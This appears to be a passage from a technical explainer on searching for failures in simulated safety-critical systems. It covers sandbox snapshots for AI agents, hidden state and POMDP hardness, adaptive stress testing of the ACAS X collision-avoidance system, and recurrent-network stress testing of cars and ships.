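The engineer could set the filter to match the true position every time, but this would hide real failures, because sensors sometimes produce wrong estimates. A short lead-in before each test is safer because the filter builds up its own estimate, but it takes more time and moves the cars away from the intended grid point. The engineer can also search for an ordinary run that reaches the failing state. If the search finds one, the failure is real, but if it doesn't, the state may still be possible.

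### Snapshots of an AI agent's computer

A snapshot from an ordinary run avoids this problem because the state has actually occurred. Recent systems can take such snapshots of the *sandbox*, the isolated environment in which an AI agent edits files and runs programs. The snapshots let a search over possible actions return to earlier states, which it has to do repeatedly.

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, found that little changes from one step of such a search to the next: on average, 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes. It also keeps frozen copies of the agent's process in memory, which it can duplicate almost immediately. Dong and colleagues measured how long different systems took to go back to an earlier state while agents repaired software:

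| Method | Time to restore |
|---|---|
| Copy the files back, restart the agent and repeat its actions | 14.2 s |
| CubeSandbox (snapshot of a whole virtual machine) | 644 ms |
| E2B (snapshot of a whole virtual machine) | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox, from a saved image | 9.3 ms |
| DeltaBox, from a frozen copy in memory | 1.9 ms |

DeltaBox takes about 11 milliseconds to save a state, but it does this while the agent waits for the language model's next response, so saving causes no delay. Managing states took 39–51% of the total time with the other systems and 1–2% with DeltaBox.

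DeltaBox has to restore files and memory together. If it restored only one, the running program's memory would no longer match the files on disk. The same kind of mismatch occurs when a tracking filter's state is inconsistent with the cars' positions.

*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies a whole running environment, including its processes, memory, files and internal network connections. The copies share memory until one changes it. In a test with a commercial chip-design program, this cut the time to make a copy from 86.5 seconds to 1.03 seconds. The program needed no changes, so the method could return software to an earlier state even if it has no save function. Guo and colleagues mention robotics simulation as a similar use, but they tested only chip-design tools.

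If a driving simulator could be restored as quickly as DeltaBox's agents, 5.67 million restores would take about three hours, compared with 66 days at one second each. The three-hour estimate is optimistic because a driving simulator usually has far more memory to restore and also uses a graphics processor.

A snapshot leaves out everything beyond the sandbox. Dong and colleagues explain that DeltaBox can't undo a write to a remote database, for example, unless the remote service cancels the change. If an agent orders a spare part and an engineer then restores the state from before the order, the agent may order the part again. The restore causes the duplicate order, although it looks like a failure of the agent. Engineers who have a copy of the remote service can avoid this by running it inside the sandbox.

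Copying a process also copies the state of any random number generator in its memory. The copies may then draw the same random numbers and behave identically, so an engineer estimating a failure probability has to give each copy a new seed.

Fast snapshots also don't help with states that no run has visited. An engineer can restore the moment before an agent deleted a file, but can't request a state in which the agent has spent three days on a project unless some run has lasted that long. Editing the files to look like three days of work would leave the agent's memory unchanged, so the two would no longer match.

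## What goes wrong when part of the state is hidden

An engineer can restore a snapshot or replay a run without knowing what state the program is in. But to fill in the value table, the engineer has to know which state's entry each result belongs in. If two different states look identical from outside, their results go into the same entry.

### Where programs keep their memory

Almost every simulator is Markov in its full state, because a computer program's next step depends only on its input and its current memory. A simulator seems to depend on its history only if the observer can't read all of that memory. A process truly depends on its history if no summary of fixed size can predict the next step. A driving program comes close to this if it logs every car it meets and searches the whole log before each decision. An engineer could treat the log as part of the state, but the log keeps growing,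 so a run would never return to an earlier state and a table of values would save no work.

Several common components carry information from one step to the next:

| Component | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Filter | An estimate built up from earlier measurements |
| Delay | Instructions that nobody has carried out yet |
| Recurrent neural network | A list of numbers that the network updates at every step and uses in the next |
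| Timer | The time since some event |

An aircraft collision avoidance system can't measure how fast another aircraft is climbing. It receives only the other aircraft's altitude, rounded to 25 feet. An aircraft climbing at 10 feet per second changes its reported altitude every 2.5 seconds, so in between, its reports look like those of an aircraft in level flight. The system therefore uses a filter to estimate the climb rate from earlier reports, and its estimates for two aircraft can be very different even when their latest reports are the same.

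### One entry for two histories

Suppose two aircraft are approaching each other. In one run, four seconds ago the collision-avoidance system told a pilot to climb. The pilot takes five seconds to respond, so the climb will begin in one second. In another run, the aircraft have the same positions and speeds, but the system has given no instruction. The failure probability is 0.1 with the climb pending and 0.9 without it.

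If the table lists only positions and speeds, both runs share one entry. An entry of 0.5 is off by 0.4 for both runs, and any other number is off by more than 0.4 for one of them.

The number that ends up in the table depends on how the engineer gathered the data. If a climb is pending in a share $q$ of the visits, the average is

$$
v = 0.1\,q + 0.9\,(1-q).
$$

| How the engineer gathered the data | $q$ | Entry |
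|---|---|---|
| Placing the aircraft directly, with no instruction pending | 0 | 0.9 |
| Runs that arrive equally often with and without a pending climb | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Runs in which the system has usually reacted already | 0.9 | 0.18 |

More data don't correct the entry in the middle row. After a million visits, its standard error is only 0.0005, but it is still wrong for both runs. If the engineer places the aircraft without clearing the pending instructions, one may remain from the previous placement. The entry then depends on the order in which the sweep visits the states.

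*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) analyses this problem for learning algorithms. It defines the value of an observation as the average value of the hidden states behind it, weighted by how often each one occurs. These weights depend on how the agent behaves while it gathers data. The values that Q-learning reaches then depend on that behaviour too, whereas in a fully observed system they are the same whatever the agent does, provided it explores enough.

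The error also spreads to states that are not ambiguous. Suppose state A always leads to the shared entry with a climb pending, and state B always leads there without one. A and B have different positions, so each has its own entry, and the correct values are 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Value iteration computes both from the shared entry and gives each 0.5. Singh and colleagues give an example with the same structure for an algorithm that updates each value from the next one. Counting the outcomes of complete runs from A and B gives the right answers because it doesn't use the shared entry.

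If an agent has to choose actions, confusing two states can cause an unlimited loss. In another example from Singh and colleagues, two states look the same but require opposite actions. The right action gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one gives $-R$ and leaves it where it is. An agent that can tell the states apart earns $R$ at every step. One that always takes the same action earns $R$ at most once and then loses $R$ at every step. Choosing at random earns nothing on average. An agent that alternates between the two actions earns $R$ at every step after at most one mistake, but it has to remember its last action.

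### Adding the memory to the state

The usual fix is to add whatever the system remembers to the state, as with the driving program's timer. This can make the list of states much longer, for example when the system has a delay.

The ACAS X prototype that Lee and colleagues tested can issue ten kinds of advisory, including "clear of conflict", which leaves the pilot free to fly as planned. With a five-second delay and one step per second, the queue holds five advisories, so it can have $10^5$ different contents. Every combination of positions and speeds therefore needs 100,000 entries instead of one, or $10^{10}$ if both aircraft have the system.

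Most of these contents would never occur, because the advice rarely changes every second. If it changes at most once in five seconds, the engineer only has to store the pending advisory and the number of seconds until the pilot acts on it. The pending advisory can be any of the nine that the pilot isn't already following, and the timer has five values. Counting the case where nothing is pending, that makes 9 × 5 + 1 = 46 possibilities instead of 100,000. Both versions must also record which advisory the pilot is following now, which multiplies the count by ten for each aircraft.

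This shortcut is valid only if a new advisory can't arrive while an earlier one is pending. In the simulations of Lee and colleagues, it can. Their pilots take five seconds to respond to an initial advisory and three seconds to respond to later ones. If the second advisory comes within two seconds of the first, the pilot skips the first. Otherwise the pilot carries out both in order:

| Second advisory issued after | Pilot acts on the first at | Pilot acts on the second at | Time with both pending |
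|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | never | 4 s | none |
| 2 s | never | 5 s | none |
| 3 s | 5 s | 6 s | 2 s |
| 4 s | 5 s | 7 s | 1 s |

In the last two rows, one advisory and one timer are not enough. Suppose an aircraft is flying level when the system advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute and, four seconds later, at 2,500. If the second advisory overwrites the first, the simulated pilot does nothing until second 7. In the correct model, the pilot starts climbing at second 5, accelerating at a quarter of $g$. Once the aircraft is climbing at 2,500 feet per minute in both models, the two altitudes differ by roughly 65 feet. Lee and colleagues define a *near mid-air collision* as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, so a 65-foot error can easily change whether an encounter counts as one. Allowing two changes within five seconds fixes this case but raises the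 number of possibilities from 46 to 856.

A different pilot model could remove the timer. If a pilot with a pending advisory starts to respond with probability 1/5 in each second, the average delay is still five seconds, but the time already spent waiting doesn't affect what happens next. The engineer then needs only ten possibilities: nothing pending, or one of nine advisories. However, about 11% of these pilots still haven't responded after ten seconds. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer explain that earlier work optimised the avoidance logic for pilots who respond deterministically, and that the system can be less safe when pilots deviate from this in flight. They extended the method to probabilistic responses.

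These repairs require the engineer to know what information the system retains. An engineer who doesn't know can store the last few observations instead. If a single car has 15 possible positions and 15 possible speeds, five observations have 225⁵ combinations, or about 580 billion. The window of observations also has to be as long as the system's memory, and in a filter the effect of old inputs shrinks but never reaches zero.

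### Probabilities over hidden states

Someone who can't observe the full state can still calculate how likely each possible state is. This probability distribution is called a *belief*. After each step, the analyst first predicts where each possible state leads, then uses Bayes' rule to account for the new observation $o$:

$$
b'(s') \;\propto\; P(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s)\, b(s).
$$

For example, ACAS X broadcasts a message to nearby aircraft when it issues an advisory. Suppose an observer assigns probability 0.5 to a pending climb and has a receiver that picks up nine in ten of these messages. If the receiver picks one up, the climb is certainly pending and the failure probability is 0.1. If it doesn't, the probability of a pending climb falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09, and the failure probability rises to 0.83.

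*Belief-State Engine* (2026) explains that the belief contains everything from the past that matters for choosing the best action. A problem with hidden states therefore becomes a fully observed problem whose states are beliefs, and value iteration applies again. But there are infinitely many beliefs, even if the system has only two hidden states. One pilot has 46 possible memories, and rounding every probability to a multiple of 0.1 still leaves 29 billion beliefs for each combination of positions and speeds.

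For a fixed system, the failure probability of a belief is the average of the failure probabilities of its states. That average can be wrong when a controller has to act on what it observes. Suppose an obstacle is hidden on the left or the right with equal probability, and the controller has to choose a side. If it knew where the obstacle was, it would never crash, so the average over the fully observed states is zero. Without that knowledge, it crashes half the time.

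The theoretical results reflect this difficulty:

| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Best controller, state fully observed | Polynomial time in the number of states |
| Best controller, hidden state, limited number of steps | PSPACE-hard |
| Best controller, hidden state, unlimited number of steps | Undecidable |
| Best controller without memory, hidden state | NP-hard |

*Undecidable* means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) contrasts undecidability with the polynomial time needed for fully observed systems, including when the goal is to reach a target. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that problems with hidden states can be PSPACE-hard even when every transition is deterministic. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that settling for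 a nearly optimal controller doesn't generally avoid the difficulty.

Limiting the controller's memory makes some of these problems decidable, though still hard. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Littman's proof that finding the best memoryless controller is NP-hard. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether controllers with a small memory can make the probability of reaching a target as close to 1 as desired.

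In practice, engineers use approximations such as QMDP, which assumes that the controller will know the full state after the current step. The engineer can then compute an ordinary table and average its scores over the belief, but the resulting controller never acts just to gather information. Similarly, the designers of ACAS X computed a table for known states, and in flight the system averages the scores over a weighted sample of the states the aircraft might be in.

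These hardness results don't directly limit a search for failures in a repeatable simulator that always starts from the same state, because the inputs so far determine the hidden state.

### Searching a sealed program through its random seeds

Lee and colleagues designed adaptive stress testing to work when part of the state is hidden. The US Federal Aviation Administration had given them prototypes of ACAS X as compiled programs. The researchers could start each program and advance it one step at a time, but they could not read or set its internal state. They connected each program to their own simulation of the sensors, pilots and aircraft movement.

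The method controls the simulation's randomness through *seeds*, the starting values that fully determine a computer's random numbers. At every step, the search chooses a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw the disturbances, which here are the pilots' random manoeuvres. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same run, so Lee and colleagues use the sequence as a label for the state it leads to. To return to that state, the search restarts the simulator and replays the seeds. This requires no snapshot, so the simulator's components can each keep their own memory without anyone having to collect it in one place.

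After each step, the simulator returns the probability density $\rho$ of the disturbance and whether a near mid-air collision has occurred. It also returns a miss distance $d$, the closest the aircraft have come to each other. The search receives the reward

$$
r = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a near mid-air collision} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log \rho & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}
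$$

where $R_E$ is zero or a positive constant. Because the logarithms add up, the most likely of the runs that end in a collision has the highest total. The miss distance guides the search before it has found any collision. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, an earlier paper on the method, explain that without the miss distance, the search would be little better than random sampling.

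The search itself is a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of the seeds it has tried. Each run starts at the root and follows the tree for as long as it can. At each point in the tree, the search either tries a new random seed or reuses the old seed $x$ with the highest score

$$
Q(x) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N(x)}} .
$$

$Q(x)$ is the average total reward from this point on after choosing $x$, $N$ is the number of visits to this point, and $N(x)$ is the number of times the search has chosen $x$ there. The second term favours seeds that the search has rarely tried. Suppose one seed has an average of −1,500 after 50 tries and another has −1,550 after five. With $c = 100$, their scores are −1,472 and −1,460, so the search tries the second seed again, despite its lower average.

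When a run leaves the tree, the search adds one new point, completes the run with random seeds, and updates the averages along the path. It also saves the best complete run separately, because its result may depend on random seeds that are not in the tree.

A point with $N$ visits can have about $0.5\,N^{0.85}$ different seeds. After 2,000 runs, the root has around 320, averaging about six visits each. A point with six visits has at most three seeds of its own. Outside the most promising branches, the search therefore controls only the first few of up to 50 steps, and the rest are random.

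### What the search found in ACAS X

In the main test, Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft that both carried the ACAS X prototype. They used a statistical model of US air traffic to draw starting positions and speeds that were likely to lead to conflicts. Each search had 2,000 iterations, each a run of up to 50 seconds. They found near mid-air collisions in 18 of the 100.

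Several of these encounters depended on the pilots' delay. In one, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded. The pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft. The system reversed its advice, but the pilot's second delay left too little time, and the aircraft nearly collided 36 seconds into the encounter. A table that omitted the pending advisory would have a single entry for this situation and others in which the pilot was not about to climb.

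Other failures involved sharp turns, sudden vertical manoeuvres, or pilots who initially flew against the advice. Lee and colleagues considered many of these extremely unlikely in practice. Their simulation probably made sudden manoeuvres too common, because it left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots earlier.

They also searched encounters between three aircraft, and compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. For the comparison, they ran two simulators with the same seeds and rewarded runs in which only one system failed:

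| Search | Encounters | Iterations per encounter | Encounters with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| Three aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 |

In some of the three-aircraft failures, all three pilots received the same climb rate, so following the advice did not separate them vertically. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. The results became part of the certification case for ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in 2018.

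Lee and colleagues also compared the tree search with direct Monte Carlo runs on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving both methods the same computing time on a laptop. Monte Carlo found no near mid-air collisions at any time limit tested, up to about 2,500 seconds. The tree search found more as the limit increased. Importance sampling would have been a stronger baseline than direct Monte Carlo. The test also doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the tree, because the search used the miss distance and the Monte Carlo runs didn't.

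### Why the other 82 encounters may not be safe

The search always returns the best run it has found, even if that run is safe. In the other 82 encounters, either no near mid-air collision was possible or the search missed one, and Lee and colleagues say they can't tell which. Since longer searches found more failures, some of the 82 probably contain one.

The search chooses each run based on earlier ones, so the 2,000 safe runs don't provide the usual statistical bound. If they were independent random runs, an engineer could be 95% confident that the failure probability from that start was below 0.15%. The 18% is the share of starting situations in which this search, with this amount of computation, found a failure. It isn't a failure probability, again because the search doesn't choose its runs independently.

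A complete table could settle the question because many paths lead to the same state. Suppose a coin moves a system one step left or right along a long line. After 20 tosses there are 1,048,576 possible sequences but only 21 possible positions. A table needs one entry per position, and each entry covers every sequence that leads there. A search that identifies states by their seeds cannot detect when two sequences have reached the same position, so it treats them as different states and explores what follows each one separately.

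In the aircraft simulation, two runs almost never reach exactly the same state, because the disturbances are continuous. The engineer would have to both read the states and group similar ones, as a grid does. The search can't group similar seeds instead, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances. If a run misses a collision by 10 feet, the search can keep the run's first few seeds and try new ones after them, but it can't make a small change to a manoeuvre.

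### Recurrent networks in place of seed histories

A neural network can treat similar situations alike if its input describes them meaningfully. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a network to choose the disturbances for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The network found more likely failures than tree search did, with fewer simulator calls. But it needed the simulator's state as input, so the method no longer worked with a black-box simulator. The state they gave it was also incomplete, because it included the relative positions and velocities of the car and the pedestrians but not the estimates stored in the car's tracking filter.

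In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) replaced this network with a recurrent one. At each step, its only input is the disturbance it generated in the previous step, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or a sensor error, and its memory holds a summary of the earlier disturbances. This is enough in principle, because the starting conditions and the disturbances fully determine what happens in the simulation. A second version also takes the starting conditions as input, so one network can cover many starts.

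The starting conditions have five variables. Koren and Kochenderfer divided each range in two, which gives 32 regions, and tested most methods only at the centre of each region. In the table, a score closer to zero means a likelier failure:

| Method | Input | Regions with a collision | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Seed history | 21 | −145.80 |
| Ordinary network | Simulator state | 29 | −139.38 |
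| Recurrent network, trained separately for each start | Previous disturbance | 30 | −125.51 |
| One recurrent network for all starts, at the centres | Previous disturbance and start | 25 | −98.85 |
| The same network, best result from anywhere in each region | Previous disturbance and start | 32 | −91.67 |

The recurrent networks trained for single starts did about as well as the ordinary ones, even without access to the simulator's state. The 32 out of 32 in the last row came from an easier test, in which the method could use the most dangerous start in each region. From the same starts as the other methods, the shared network found only 25 collisions, although the most likely of them was more probable than any the others found.

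A seed history always identifies the exact state, but a network's learned summary may be almost the same for two histories even though only one has an avoidance manoeuvre pending. The network would then choose the same disturbance for both. Any collision it finds is still real, because the simulator runs the complete system, but the network may miss others.

*Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) recommends adaptive stress testing for finding rare dangerous situations in adaptive spacecraft, which have too many possible behaviours to test exhaustively. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a simulated ship made of functional mock-up units, whose internal states may be inaccessible. To try to cause a collision, a recurrent network chooses up to five new waypoints for each of two other ships, based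 on what it has observed so far.

Sitorus and colleagues trained this network and two alternatives without memory five times each, then counted collisions in the 100 traffic situations they had used for training:

| Method | Average collisions per 100 situations | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a recurrent network | 66.8 | 2.2 | 64–69 |
| PPO without memory | 65.2 | 5.0 | 58–71 |
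| Soft Actor-Critic, without memory | 51.8 | 5.4 | 43–57 |

The paper concludes that memory appears to help with the limited observations, but the evidence is weak. In the first round of training, the recurrent version, which has memory, led by 68 to 58. Over five rounds the gap shrank to 1.6, well within the random variation, and the version without memory scored higher in three of them. The current observations may already contain most of the information the attacking ships need. The recurrent version did give more consistent results, which matters when each training run takes about five days on 64 processor cores.

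In some situations no method caused a collision, and Sitorus and colleagues could explain why. In one, the first attacking ship started too far away to intercept the other ship, and the second attacker was too slow. An explanation like this is better evidence that a situation is safe than a failed search is, but it applies only to the ships and manoeuvres in the simulation.

They then changed the ship under test so that it avoided collisions by turning to port instead of starboard. The trained network's success rate fell from 68% to 19%. After more training on both versions of the ship, the rate rose to 55%. An engineer who tested the new version only with the network from before this extra training could have mistaken the drop to 19% for a large improvement in safety.
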